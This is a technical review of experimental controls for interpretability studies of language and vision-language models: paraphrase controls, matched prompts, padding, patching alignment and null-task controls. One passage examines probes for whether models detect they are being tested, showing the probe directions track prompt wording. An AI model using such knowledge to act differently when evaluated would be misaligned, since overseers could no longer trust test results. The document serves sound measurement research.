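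*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested text-only models that play the participants in behavioral studies. It compared three wordings of one prompt design with four designs that differed in more than wording. For DeepSeek V3.2, the score varied by 13.3 percentage points across wordings and 24.4 across designs in one study, and by 1.3 and 8.1 points in another. For Mistral Nemo, the figures were 6.0 and 13.0 points in the first study, and 2.4 and 3.2 in the second. The range across wordings was therefore between 16 and 75 percent of the range across designs. This slightly understates the effect of wording, since three values tend to span a smaller range than four.

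*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) provides the clearest result on hidden states. Researchers who study whether text-only models can detect that they are being tested often compute the difference between a model's average hidden states under prompts that announce a test and under prompts that resemble ordinary use. This difference is a direction that supposedly represents awareness of being tested. Noël wrote six wordings for each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical task text into every prompt.

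Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of wordings but different tasks, and 0.37 (an angle of 68 degrees) when they came from different pairs of wordings. Only 27 percent of the variance in direction was common to all wordings.

The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Noël kept one wording that announced a test, varied the wording for ordinary use, and correlated the resulting scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. Three ordinary-use wordings gave correlations of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Four models is a small sample, but each slope was fairly stable when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test items. Adding more items would not have revealed the problem, because a single task text was enough to recover almost the same direction as the full set. Similarly, an instruction contrast with one wording per task can give results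 that are very consistent over a thousand images but that another wording would not reproduce.

### When the prompt names something in the picture

Suppose the text before the picture is "This picture was in the red folder. Focus on the shape of each object in the image." The image tokens of the red heart can attend to the word "red". If their queries match that word's key better than the green triangle's queries do, they take in more of the word's value vector. This may strengthen the representation of red already in their hidden states. The red patches would then stand out even though the text asks only about shape.

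An instruction that singles out an object usually names it, as in the robot-control experiment described earlier, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of mentioning the object. Song and colleagues used a caption as a control, but it names every object in the picture, so it can't show what happens when a prompt names only one.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of mention on the image tokens of a vision-language model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte avoided a related problem in their text data. They asked whether sentences such as "I have 3 apples" contained any prime numbers, or any numbers greater than 5, rather than "Is the number exactly 3?", which a model could answer by finding the same symbol twice. A picture contains no symbol to match, but models trained on captions have learned to associate "red" with red patches, so a similar shortcut is plausible.

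One could test for it by changing "red folder" to "green folder" and keeping the rest of the prompt. Let H be the strength of the heart's red component and T the strength of the triangle's green component, measured with the color directions of Song and colleagues. The effect of mention is then

(H under "red" − H under "green") − (T under "red" − T under "green").

This is positive if naming a color strengthens the object that has it. Both prompts have the same task, and they have the same length if each color word is one token.

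The same test works for the word "color". A researcher could put "This picture came from a color printer." before the shape prompt and, as a baseline, replace it with a sentence of equal length that doesn't contain "color". If the printer sentence raised the color components as much as the color prompt does, the measure would not distinguish a color task from a mention of the word.

### How strongly different questions change the final token

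Cheng and Kriegeskorte offer the broadest comparison of prompts that covers both text-only and vision-language models. Their text-only models were OPT 2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and their vision-language models were BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Each type of model saw three datasets, with between 1,000 and 1,920 items in each:

| Text | Images |
|---|---|
| 1,920 stories with different topics and emotions | 1,920 pictures with different scenes and artistic styles |
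| 1,440 passages with different topics and writing styles | 1,600 photographs with different content and emotions |
| 1,247 texts that contain numbers | 1,000 photographs with different numbers of people |

They compared six kinds of prompt pair, always at the final prompt token. The examples below are from the stories.

| First question | Second question | Change in hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | "What emotion does this text express?" | among the two largest |
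| "What is the capital of France?" | "Does this text express joy?" | among the two largest |
| "What emotion does this text express?" | "Does this text express joy?" | intermediate |
| "What topic is this text about?" | "What emotion does this text express?" | intermediate |
| "Is this about a career?" | "Does this text express joy?" | intermediate |
| "Does this text express joy?" | "Does this text express sadness?" | smallest |

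The ranking matches the differences in task, but it also matches the differences in wording and expected answer, so it doesn't show which of the three matters. The two questions in the last row share four of their five words, and both call for a yes or a no. The question about France shares hardly any words with the others, and it makes the model prepare to say "Paris".

Length is a less likely explanation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte don't report matching their prompts for length, and the prompts they quote range from three words ("What is 2+2?") to eight. But the questions about France and about emotion both have six words, and that pair is in a group with one of the largest changes.

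### A shift that leaves the pictures' arrangement alone

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked what kind of change turns the states under one prompt into the states under another. They fitted increasingly flexible maps and tested each on held-out items. The simplest map adds the same vector to every state. In all six groups, it explained more of the change than any of the more flexible maps added, and it dominated in the early layers.

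Such a shift, b, leaves all distances between pictures unchanged, because (x + b) − (y + b) = x − y, where x and y are the states for two pictures. The normalized distance between prompts can therefore be large even when red objects are no closer to other red objects than before. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte instead measured whether items with the same answer to the second question lay close together, the two prompts differed clearly only in the top layers. An onset layer based on this measure would be much later than one based on the distance between prompts.

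The shift does carry some information, though. In one test, LLaVA-OneVision received a photograph and the question about France. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the final-token state at layer 22 with a version shifted toward the question "How many people are in this image?" The model then answered "two" instead of "Paris", but it answered "two" however many people were in the photograph. When the map could also rotate and rescale the states, the answers varied with the photograph and included "zero", "four" and "five". The shift thus seems to have determined the kind of answer, while the specific answer for each photograph depended on the rotation and rescaling.

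Subtracting each prompt's own mean state removes the whole shift, whether it comes from wording or task, so it is best to report both the corrected and uncorrected distances.

### What happened when only the target question was reworded

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also ran a paraphrase test, with three rewordings of the second question. They fitted a map from the first question to a rewording, then checked how well it predicted the states under the original wording for new items. The score is

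R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared distance between the two original prompts).

It has a useful interpretation for the map that only adds a vector. Apart from sampling error, replacing the original wording with a rewording lowers the score by

‖mean state under original − mean state under rewording‖² / D,

where D is the average squared distance between the states of an item under the two original questions. The drop is therefore the effect of new wording as a share of the effect of a new question.

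They ran this test in two settings and published the results as curves, without a table of values. In Llama 3, for stories and questions about emotion, the rewordings scored almost as well as the original in all but the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, for pictures and questions about artistic style, they came close only in the deeper layers. In the shallower layers, changing the wording had a substantial effect compared with changing the question. Changing the question makes little difference in early layers, so even a small effect of wording can be large by comparison.

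An early onset at the final token of LLaVA-OneVision would therefore be doubtful without a paraphrase control. We can't tell from the test whether vision-language models are generally more sensitive to wording, because it covered one model of each type, on different data. It also didn't cover the image tokens.

### Do relevant prompts improve a representation?

If a model uses an instruction to prepare its representation for a task, a relevant instruction should make the needed information easier to read out. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* with three older text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They put 25 templates around the texts of eight datasets. Five templates each were about toxic language, sentiment, topics and whether one sentence follows from another. The other five were lists of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring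 tooth scale?" They also ran each text without a template.

For each template, they trained a new linear probe to predict the correct label from the model's states. The table shows some of the results for last-layer states averaged over all tokens. Scores are percentages, and the relevant templates are in bold.

| Task | Model | No template | Random words | Toxicity | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
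| Toxic comments | BERT | 60.65 | 61.11 | **61.55** | 61.57 | 61.09 |
| Toxic comments | GPT-2 | 60.25 | 59.28 | **59.63** | 59.64 | 59.84 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | **87.28** | 86.95 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | **90.48** | 90.53 |
| News topics | BERT | 90.37 | 90.36 | 90.46 | 90.43 | **90.38** |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 91.37 | 91.40 | 91.42 | 91.37 | **91.37** |

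The differences are small and follow no clear pattern. In the full results, the relevant templates scored highest in 8 of 29 comparisons, compared with about 6 expected by chance. They beat the random words in 19 of 29. Six of those 19 come from the two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, where the probes did little better than guessing.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy conclude that a template's relevance doesn't consistently improve the representation. But they trained a probe on up to 160,000 labeled texts, so it may have found nearly all the available information without help from the template. None of the three models had been trained to follow instructions. The templates also ranged from two to 13 words, so they differed in length as well as relevance.

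A side experiment by Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy shows why a linear probe retrained for each prompt can miss most of what the prompt does. They ran the template and the text through BERT separately and averaged the two results, so each template added the same vector to every text. The probe scores for toxic comments stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 for all templates. The probe can absorb a uniform shift by moving its boundary, so it cannot detect the component that accounted for most of the explained change in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments.

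An older paper, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), tested whether text-only models use the meaning of an instruction by asking them whether one sentence follows from another. With a few training examples, the models learned as fast from templates that contained an irrelevant sentence as from proper instructions. Without any examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78 percent both when the template asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" It would have scored 52.7 percent if it had judged the grammar.

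Newer models follow unusual instructions much better if they are large enough. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to answer reading questions incorrectly. Of the questions each model could answer under a normal instruction, the model with 0.8 billion parameters still answered 96 percent correctly, compared with 25 percent for the 9-billion model and 4 percent for the 27-billion model. Size didn't help on every task. When asked for twice the answer to certain arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored the request in 18 percent of cases and the 9-billion model in 5 percent.

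Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked the 9-billion-parameter model to give the opposite of the true sentiment of financial news, it failed to comply in 57 percent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three wordings. In an experiment that compares instructions, a model of this size might follow one wording and ignore another, but its hidden states would differ whether or not it complied, because the words differ.

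### Testing a probe on wordings it has not seen

A *paraphrase control* tests whether an effect persists when the task stays the same and the wording changes. In the strongest design, researchers write several wordings, use each of them for every task, and show the same pictures under all the resulting prompts. They then train a probe on some wordings and test it on others. For the color and shape tasks, the prompts could look like this:

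| Use | Color | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Focus on the color of each object in the image." | "Focus on the shape of each object in the image." |
| Training | "Which color does each object have?" | "Which shape does each object have?" |
| Test with a familiar key word | "Pay attention to the color of everything here." | "Pay attention to the shape of everything here." |
| Test with a new key word | "Notice how each object is painted." | "Notice how each object is outlined." |

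A probe that passes the first test may still rely on a trace of the word "color". The second test guards against this, but imperfectly, because the vectors for "color" and "painted" may be similar even before the model has processed them.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) illustrates why experiments must pair every wording with every task. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes distinguished exam-style test prompts from casual everyday prompts with nearly 100 percent accuracy. They could do so from the format alone, because only the test prompts looked like exams. The study therefore added casual test prompts and exam-style everyday prompts, so that the format no longer revealed whether a prompt was a test.

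A probe can also fail on a new wording because the wording shifts all its scores, even if the scores still separate the tasks. Suppose the probe gives −1 to all color states and +1 to all shape states, with the boundary at 0. If a new wording adds 3 to both, the scores become 2 and 4, and the probe labels everything as shape. Accuracy falls to 50 percent, although the two tasks are as far apart as before. AUROC, computed separately for each new wording, would still be 1 because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reporting both accuracy and AUROC helps distinguish a shift in the scores from a loss of separation between the tasks.

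It also helps to know how well the text alone predicts the task. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one classifier on hidden states and another of the same kind on sequences of three to five characters from the input. In a paraphrase control, the character classifier would use the same training and test wordings as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may reflect only the words, as in half of the cases Ghosh and colleagues tested. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found that a probe could separate requests at an AUROC of 0.96 without seeing the photograph. Noël found that counts of individual words separated the test items used in earlier studies at 0.993, while length alone reached 0.595.

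### Comparing the variation between tasks and between wordings

The same data can show how much of a measured distance comes from wording. Assume that the task moves the average state by a vector t and that each wording adds a random vector with an average squared length of σ². For simplicity, each task has its own wordings. If we average over W wordings per task, the expected squared distance between the two tasks is

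‖t‖² + 2σ²/W.

Suppose the task difference contributes ‖t‖² = 4 to the squared distance between two tasks, and wording has variance σ² = 6. With one wording per task, the expected squared distance is 4 + 12 = 16, and three quarters of it comes from wording. With ten wordings per task, it is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, and less than a quarter comes from wording. We can also estimate the wording term and subtract it, because the average squared distance between two wordings of the same task is 2σ². If each wording appears with every task, any effect it has equally on both tasks cancels out, and only the part of its effect that differs between tasks remains.

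Noël calculated how much different kinds of additional data would improve model comparisons, using a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient was 0.018 with one pair of wordings. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison takes about nine wordings if models differ as much as published results imply. This estimate is for comparing text-only models, so comparing instructions may take more or fewer wordings, but adding pictures cannot make up for having only one.

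*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied a similar control to answers instead of instructions, to test whether a text-only model's states reflect correctness or style. Each answer appeared in five versions, and the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions (4,223.64 versus 242.80). A probe trained on original answers reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

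The result is encouraging, but the control was mild. The new versions only put phrases such as "Simply put" or "The answer is" in front of the same answer, so they kept every word a probe might have relied on. The study also measured the variance in a part of the state space selected for separating correct from incorrect answers, which favors a high ratio. The drop from 0.998 on the training data to 0.926 combines the effects of new wording and new questions.

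### Why paraphrases are weaker evidence than they look

Paraphrases by one author tend to share words. The three instructions that Farajidizaji and Raina wrote for answering reading questions wrongly all contain "incorrect" or "incorrectly". A probe trained on two of them could recognize the third by that word. The formula above would also underestimate the effect of wording, because it treats wordings as independent, and one author's wordings resemble one another more than different people's do. Paraphrases all written by one language model probably have the same problem. It is better to collect wordings from several people and models and to hold out one source at a time.

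Paraphrases also differ in length. The same three instructions have 9, 15 and 22 words, so differences in their results include the effects of moving the image and adding tokens. Researchers can use only paraphrases with the same number of tokens, or change a single word in a fixed sentence, but the control then covers a narrower range of wordings.

Some paraphrases change the task. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy count "Is the sentiment of this comment positive or negative?" and "What emotions are conveyed in this text?" as templates for the same task, although the answer to the first is one of two labels and the answer to the second is a list of emotions. In the running example, "Name the color of each object" requires a three-word reply, while "Focus on the color of each object" specifies no reply. If such prompts count as one task, the estimated effect of wording includes differences between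 tasks, and the control can hide a real effect.

Checking the answers catches some of these cases. If two wordings lead the model to give different kinds of answer for the same pictures, they don't belong in the same group. This check works poorly for instructions like "Focus on the color", which don't ask for a particular answer. Adding the same question after the image makes the answers comparable without changing the image tokens, but the question may override the instruction that came before the image. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment can instead judge whether two such instructions ask for the same thing.

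## How can two instructions be matched token by token?

*Matched prompts* are two instructions that set different tasks but have equal token counts, line up position by position, and differ only in the words that set the task. The shape prompt and the color prompt are such a pair. A paraphrase control instead keeps the task and varies the wording.

### Building a pair

1. Write one sentence with one slot, such as "Focus on the ___ of each object in the image."
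2. Fill the slot with words that the model's own tokenizer encodes in the same number of tokens. Test them inside the sentence, because a word after a space and the same word at the start of a line can have different entries.
3. Tokenize the complete input, including the system message and the chat markers, and compare the two lists. They should have the same length and differ only in the slot.
4. Show the same picture at the same resolution, so that both runs have the same number of image tokens.
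5. Read the hidden state at the same index in both runs, and check that the same token stands there.

Under both prompts, the image then starts at the same index, each image token can attend to the same number of tokens, and the arrays have the same size. The words "Focus on the" come before the slot, so the earlier check that the system message has identical hidden states in both runs also covers them.

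When no suitable word has the right number of tokens, rewriting the sentence for both tasks is safer than padding one of the prompts.

### One-slot templates in practice

Song and colleagues built most of their prompts for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B this way. Their pictures combine six colors with six shapes, and no two objects in a picture share a color or a shape. Each object fills a square of 4 by 4 image tokens, so its 16 tokens are easy to identify.

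They used three tasks to study how a model marks the *referent*, the object that a question is about. Counting and yes/no questions had five templates each, and spatial questions had ten. The table shows some of these templates filled in for the picture with the red heart, green triangle and blue cross, along with two other kinds of pair they used.

| Pair | First prompt | Second prompt | Words |
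|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | "How many red shapes are there in the image?" | "How many purple shapes are there in the image?" | 9 and 9 |
| Yes/no | "Is there a heart shape in the image?" | "Is there a star shape in the image?" | 8 and 8 |
| Spatial | "What shape is left of the green triangle?" | "What shape is right of the green triangle?" | 8 and 8 |
| Negation | "How many red shapes are there in the image?" | "How many not red shapes are there in the image?" | 9 and 10 |
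| Front/back | a request to describe only the front one of two overlapping shapes | the same request for the one at the back | 11 and 9 |

The spatial pair gives the cleanest comparison because neither question names the object it is about. Both name only the triangle, and the word "left" or "right" determines whether the question is about the heart or the cross. A counting or yes/no question names the referent's own color or shape, so a change at the referent could come from the mention alone.

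### Comparing two objects under one prompt

The probes of Song and colleagues had to tell referents from other objects, with both kinds taken from the same picture under the same prompt. This protects them from many surface differences. Suppose that the state of object o under prompt p is

h(o, p) = v(o) + c(p) + r(o, p),

where v(o) reflects the object itself, c(p) is any change that the prompt causes equally across the whole image, and r(o, p) depends on whether the question is about o. The difference between two objects is then

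h(o₁, p) − h(o₂, p) = v(o₁) − v(o₂) + r(o₁, p) − r(o₂, p).

The term c(p) has dropped out, whether it came from the prompt's length, its position or an odd word. The v terms remain, but they don't predict the label, because the same object is the referent in some examples and not in others. Real networks are not additive, so some of c(p) may remain too.

Effects that vary across the image do not cancel. Extra words change the first image tokens more than the last ones, as the calculation with attention sinks showed. This difference would matter if referents tended to lie near the top left. The answer to a "left" question always lies to the left of the landmark, so the experiment needs equal numbers of "left" and "right" questions.

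### What the three control prompts test

The probes stayed at chance with three control prompts: an empty string, a caption of the objects in the picture, and a caption of three objects whose colors and shapes do not appear in the picture. Song and colleagues conclude that the goal in the prompt drives the change, not the mere mention of an object.

I don't think these controls can support that conclusion. With a caption, the input doesn't indicate "left" or "right", because those labels come from a question the model never received. Even a perfect probe would therefore score 50 percent on a balanced set, whether caption length had a huge effect on the image tokens or none. The captions also can't test the effect of mentioning an object, since each caption names either every object in the picture or none.

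The controls rule out the possibility that the pictures alone reveal the referents. If referents were more often at the left edge, for example, a probe could find them without a question in the prompt, and its accuracy with the captions would have been above 50 percent.

To test the effect of length, researchers need a longer prompt that still defines the label, such as "Please look at the picture carefully before you answer. What shape is left of the green triangle?" They could apply the probe trained on the short questions to this prompt and see whether it stays as accurate at each layer. The ten spatial templates already allow a small version of this test, because they put three to five words around the phrase that identifies the object. Researchers could train a probe on the shorter templates and test it on the longer ones.

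### Steering, and a pair that doesn't match

To test whether the model uses the referent signal, Song and colleagues ran each picture under both prompts of a pair. They took an object's state when it was the referent, subtracted its state when it was not, and averaged the difference over many pictures. They added this *steering vector* to an object's tokens across a block of 15 layers. If the picture has one green shape and the question is "How many green shapes are there?", adding the vector to the blue cross should change the answer from 1 to 2.

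On questions that the model had answered correctly before, this worked in about 60 percent of cases for counting and in nearly all cases for the easiest tasks. Random vectors of the same length did worse, but with a large enough coefficient they could also turn a 1 into a 0 or a yes into a no, since damaging the object is enough for that. Song and colleagues therefore used only coefficients below the point where random vectors began to succeed.

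The prompt stays the same while the vector is added, so prompt length can't explain the new answer. But length can affect the vector itself through the negation pairs. The heart is the referent under "red", and the triangle and the cross are the referents under "not red". Let r be the true referent signal and s the change that the extra word causes at every object. The heart contributes r − s because it is the referent in the shorter prompt, and the other two contribute r + s each because they are referents in the longer one. If all three count equally, the average is r + s/3, so a third of the length effect stays in the vector. Comparing "truly red" with "not red" would have matched the prompts in word count.

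Song and colleagues left out the negation pairs for counting and yes/no questions in InternVL3 because the vectors steered poorly with them. The mismatch in length may have contributed, but the model may also have had trouble with a phrase like "not red shapes". The probes are unaffected because they used only the first prompt of each pair.

Vectors computed from counting and yes/no questions also worked on spatial questions, where the text doesn't name the referent, so they probably reflect more than the mention of an object. Spatial vectors, however, worked poorly on counting questions. Vectors computed from the colored shapes also worked on a set of 100 photographs.

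### A measure in which uniform shifts cancel

The directions described in the first section are the basis for the result that the shape prompt strengthens an object's shape and the color prompt strengthens its color. Each direction comes from the difference between the average for one attribute and the average over all objects. If the six shapes are equally common, their six differences therefore add up to zero.

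If one prompt adds the same vector to every object's tokens, because of its length or for any other reason, the heart component of the hearts, the star component of the stars and so on can each change by a different amount. Averaged over the six shapes, these changes roughly cancel (exactly, if the six differences have the same length before scaling). A uniform shift therefore can't produce the rise that Song and colleagues found over 5,000 pictures. Stretching all the states uniformly could raise the components, but it would raise those for shape and color together. When Song and colleagues compared the shape prompt directly with the color prompt, shape rose and color fell.

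The same arithmetic weakens one of their controls. When the components for shapes in the picture rose, those for absent shapes fell, and the researchers interpret this fall as active suppression. But if the heart component rises by 5 for a heart, the other five shape components have to fall by 1 on average, so at least part of the fall is built into the measure.

Their main analysis compared both prompts with a baseline, the caption, which names every object's color and shape. If naming an attribute strengthens it, that baseline is already raised. The direct comparison of the two matched prompts avoids this problem.

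The front/back prompts differ by two words, but this probably matters little. Asking for either object strengthened that object's attributes, whereas an effect of length alone would have to favor one object and work against the other.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depend on these changes. They froze the referent's tokens from a chosen layer onward, and the model became less confident in the correct answer whichever layer they started from. But freezing stops every change at those tokens, so the test doesn't show whether the growth of shape and color in particular matters.

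### Swapping the name of one object

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the study of two robot-control models from the first section, makes a similar comparison within each image when it swaps object names. It used 100 camera frames from ten simulated tasks and five substitute names for each frame, or 500 swaps per model. For each layer, the table shows the average change in the keys on a named object, divided by the average change on patches that held neither object.

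| Layers | π0.5, requested object | π0.5, substitute | π0, requested object | π0, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 6–11 | 1.65 | 1.94 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 12–17 | 1.62 | 1.84 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

These are medians, but the direction was the same in every task and every group of layers. In π0.5 the ratio was never below 1.17, and in π0 it was never above 0.89.

The names vary in length. For example, "butter" is one word and "alphabet soup" is two. In these models the image comes first and can attend to the later text, so a longer name doesn't change the image's position, but it adds a token that competes for attention. If this changed all patches by the same amount, it would push the ratio toward 1 in both models. That could make the contrast between the models look smaller than it is, but it could not create the contrast.

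In π0.5 the concentration on the named objects appears in the first group of layers and doesn't grow afterwards. An onset rule based on this ratio would therefore place the onset in one of the first layers. We would also expect a simple match between a name and the patches that fit it to occur there, so the early onset doesn't show that the model has computed what to do with the object.

The study also checked that the change reaches the image tokens through their attention to the instruction. When it blocked that attention, swapping the name changed nothing at the object's patches. In 200 attempts, π0.5 first closed its gripper on a relocated target 29 times without the block and 0 times with it.

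### The same token in last place

Studies that read the final prompt token have to match that token as well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) faced this problem with text-only models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained linear probes to separate true from false statements and asked whether an instruction changes the direction a probe learns. The plain prompt was a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." The instructed prompt put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, so the two prompts ended in different tokens.

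In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions had low similarity in most layers and were almost perpendicular for simple facts. Because the plain version ends in a period and the instructed one in a colon, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon with a period. This made almost no difference, and they conclude that the identity of the last token has little effect.

They also tried the instruction without "Answer", and here the direction was closely aligned with that of the plain statement. The results fit into a table with one empty cell:

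| | Nothing after the statement | "Answer:" or "Answer." after it |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | the baseline | not tested |
| "Is the following correct?" | close to the baseline | far from the baseline |

The period after "Answer" is the same token as the period after "France", but it serves a different function because the model is about to reply. Only the version without "Answer" matches the baseline in both the last token and the sentence before it, and in that version the instruction changed little. Much of the effect that the paper attributes to instructions may therefore come from the final "Answer" cue. The instruction probably adds something, since two irrelevant openings with the same number of tokens, also followed by "Answer:", moved the direction less. Testing "Answer:" without an instruction would show how much the instruction adds.

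In a vision-language model, the chat markers usually make the last token the same under every prompt. Adding a request like "Reply with one word" before the markers changes what the model computes at that token, just as adding "Answer:" does, so the request should appear in both prompts or in neither.

### Fixing the index as well as the token

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two text-only models multiple-choice questions and asked for either the correct options or the wrong ones. The instructions in each pair differed in one word, such as "Correct" and "Wrong". The researchers added a new, untrained token to the end of every prompt and read its state. If one instruction had fewer tokens, they padded it on the left so that the new token had the same index in both runs.

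In Qwen2.5 7B, the states under the two instructions overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle and separated less toward the end. Gao and colleagues then showed that the separated states affect the answers by exchanging them between the two runs in layers 11 to 20. Accuracy on Chinese medical questions rose from 77.1 to 80.3 percent when the prompt asked for correct options, and from 74.4 to 77.5 percent when it asked for wrong ones.

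They did not test how much the equal index matters. Moving the new token in front of the options, or in front of the whole question, made more than 95 percent of the outputs unusable. But these are large moves, and without a failure rate for the same placements when no states are exchanged, it's hard to say what caused the failures.

Gao and colleagues also describe pairs that they rejected. English and Chinese versions of the same instruction were easy to tell apart in all layers, from shallow to deep. Prompts for a direct answer and prompts for explicit reasoning differed most in the middle and late layers. The paper gives no numbers for these preliminary tests, but the pattern makes sense, since a pair that differs in every word can be told apart almost from the start, while a pair that differs in one word separated clearly only in the middle layers.

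### Patching between prompts of different length

Activation patching requires a rule for which state replaces which. If the prompts are matched token by token, the state at index i in one prompt replaces the state at index i in the other. Otherwise, the experimenter has to decide which tokens correspond.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) patched between prompts of 166 and 142 tokens in a text-only Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Both prompts offer a small sum in 6 months or a large one in 10 years. The longer prompt has an extra 24-token section, at positions 83 to 106, that sets a time horizon of 8 months. The model chose the small sum with this section and the large one without it.

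Headings such as SITUATION and TASK divide both prompts into sections, and the researchers used these as anchors. Between anchors they interpolated. If a section runs from a to b in one prompt and from a′ to b′ in the other, position i corresponds to

a′ + (i − a)·(b′ − a′)/(b − a),

rounded to a whole number. For sections of equal length this is only a shift, so position 130 in the longer prompt corresponds to 106 in the shorter one.

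The extra section has no counterpart in the shorter prompt, and the procedure matched its tokens with those of the following section, which is about something else. When the researchers wrote states from the shorter prompt into the longer one, the disruption was greatest around positions 95 to 105, within the extra section. They conclude that the model stores the deadline there. This is plausible, but the patch both removed the deadline and inserted the states of unrelated words, and either change could disrupt the choice.

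Patching in the opposite direction gives firmer evidence. States from the longer prompt restored the choice of the small sum mostly around positions 130 to 140, where the reply begins and the tokens have real counterparts in the other prompt.

A matched version would keep the extra section in both prompts and change "8 months" to "8 decades". If "months" and "decades" are each a single token, every token in one prompt then has a counterpart at the same position in the other, including the tokens in the deadline.

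Image tokens are easier to align than text because both runs contain the same patches. Researchers only have to match them by row and column instead of by index. The image starts at index 32 under the color prompt and at index 41 under the long color prompt, so patching by index from the long run into the short one would write the first patch's state over the tenth's. Patching hidden states is also better than patching cached keys, because implementations usually store keys after rotating them, and a transplanted key would still encode its old position.

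### Where to put padding

The effect of padding an instruction to equalize length depends on where the padding is and whether other tokens can attend to it. Language models normally mask padding, so it receives no attention.

*Padding Tone* (2025) shows what can happen when a model doesn't mask padding. Text-to-image systems commonly pad prompts to a fixed length, and the study looked at six of them. It encoded each prompt with its padding, replaced either the words or the padding with padding encoded without a prompt, and generated images from the result.

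In LLaMA-UNet, which uses a language model adapted for image generation, the padding alone produced pictures that matched the prompt. Their measured distance from pictures made with the full prompt was 0.48, compared with 7.37 for pictures made with only the words. Most of the information was in the padding closest to the prompt. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text encoder left the padding nearly empty, but the image generator later used it to store information. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL did not use the padding.

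LLaMA-UNet learned some of this use of padding in training. When the researchers weakened the adaptation, fewer padding tokens carried information. An ordinary vision-language model may therefore make less use of visible padding, but it isn't safe to assume that padding carries no information. The table shows the effects of different kinds of padding when the instruction comes before the image.

| Padding | Size of the arrays | Index of the image | What image tokens can attend to |
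|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, before the instruction | equal | equal only if the model counts padding | still differs in number |
| Masked, after the image | equal | still differs | still differs in number |
| Visible, before the instruction | equal | equal | equal in number |
| Visible, between instruction and image | equal | equal | equal in number, but the padding can carry the instruction |

If the padding has to be visible, it should go before the instruction, where the causal mask prevents it from taking in information about the task. Padding between the instruction and the image could take in information from the instruction and pass it to the image tokens, and the shorter prompt would have more of this padding. In either position, the padding is still text that the other prompt lacks, and a long run of one repeated token can become an attention sink. Masked padding avoids these problems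 but mainly evens out rounding differences. If only position matters, setting the position indices by hand is cleaner.

### The word that has to change

Matching can remove every difference between two prompts except the one that sets the task. Identical prompts would produce identical hidden states, with nothing to indicate which task to do. In the shape and color prompts, a single token both sets the task and changes the input vector, so adding more pictures cannot separate the two effects.

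It is possible, however, to make the task depend on a combination of words instead of a single one:

| Prompt | Task |
|---|---|
| "A means color and B means shape. Focus on A." | color |
| "A means shape and B means color. Focus on B." | color |
| "A means color and B means shape. Focus on B." | shape |
| "A means shape and B means color. Focus on A." | shape |

Every prompt contains "color" and "shape" once, and all four prompts have the same length if each letter and each of these two words is one token. The two prompts for each task use each definition once and each final letter once. Any separate effects of the definition and the letter on the image tokens would therefore contribute equally to both tasks' averages, so a difference between the averages has to come from the two in combination. Softmax alone would produce a tiny difference from the first layer on, so the measure still needs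 a threshold.

A drawback of this design is that the model has to follow an indirect instruction, which a small model may fail to do. Working out what "A" means also takes some layers, so the onset could be later than with a prompt that contains the word "color". And although no single word identifies the task, the combination of words still must, because the model has no other information about what to do.

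## What can stand in for an instruction that sets no task?

Experiments with matched prompts compare one task with another. If both tasks change the image tokens in the same way, for instance by making objects stand out from the background, the comparison won't show that change. Detecting it requires a *null-task control*, a text that replaces the instruction and sets none of the tasks under study.

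### Seven candidates

The table lists the usual candidates, with examples that could replace the color prompt. All but the first have ten words, like the color prompt, so their token counts should be close and easy to make equal.

| Control | Example | What it holds equal | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | (empty) | picture, system message | length, position of the image, all wording |
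| Neutral filler | "One two three four five six seven eight nine ten." | length, position | grammar, vocabulary, any reaction to a list |
| Random tokens | "ledger salt of run which envelope north seven tin under" | length, position, if desired also probability | grammar, any reaction to gibberish |
| Fluent unrelated text | "The committee met on Tuesday and approved the new budget." | length, position, grammar | topic, and the fact that it requests nothing |
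| Irrelevant question | "What is the name of the capital city of France?" | length, position, grammar, presence of a request | the answer that the model prepares |
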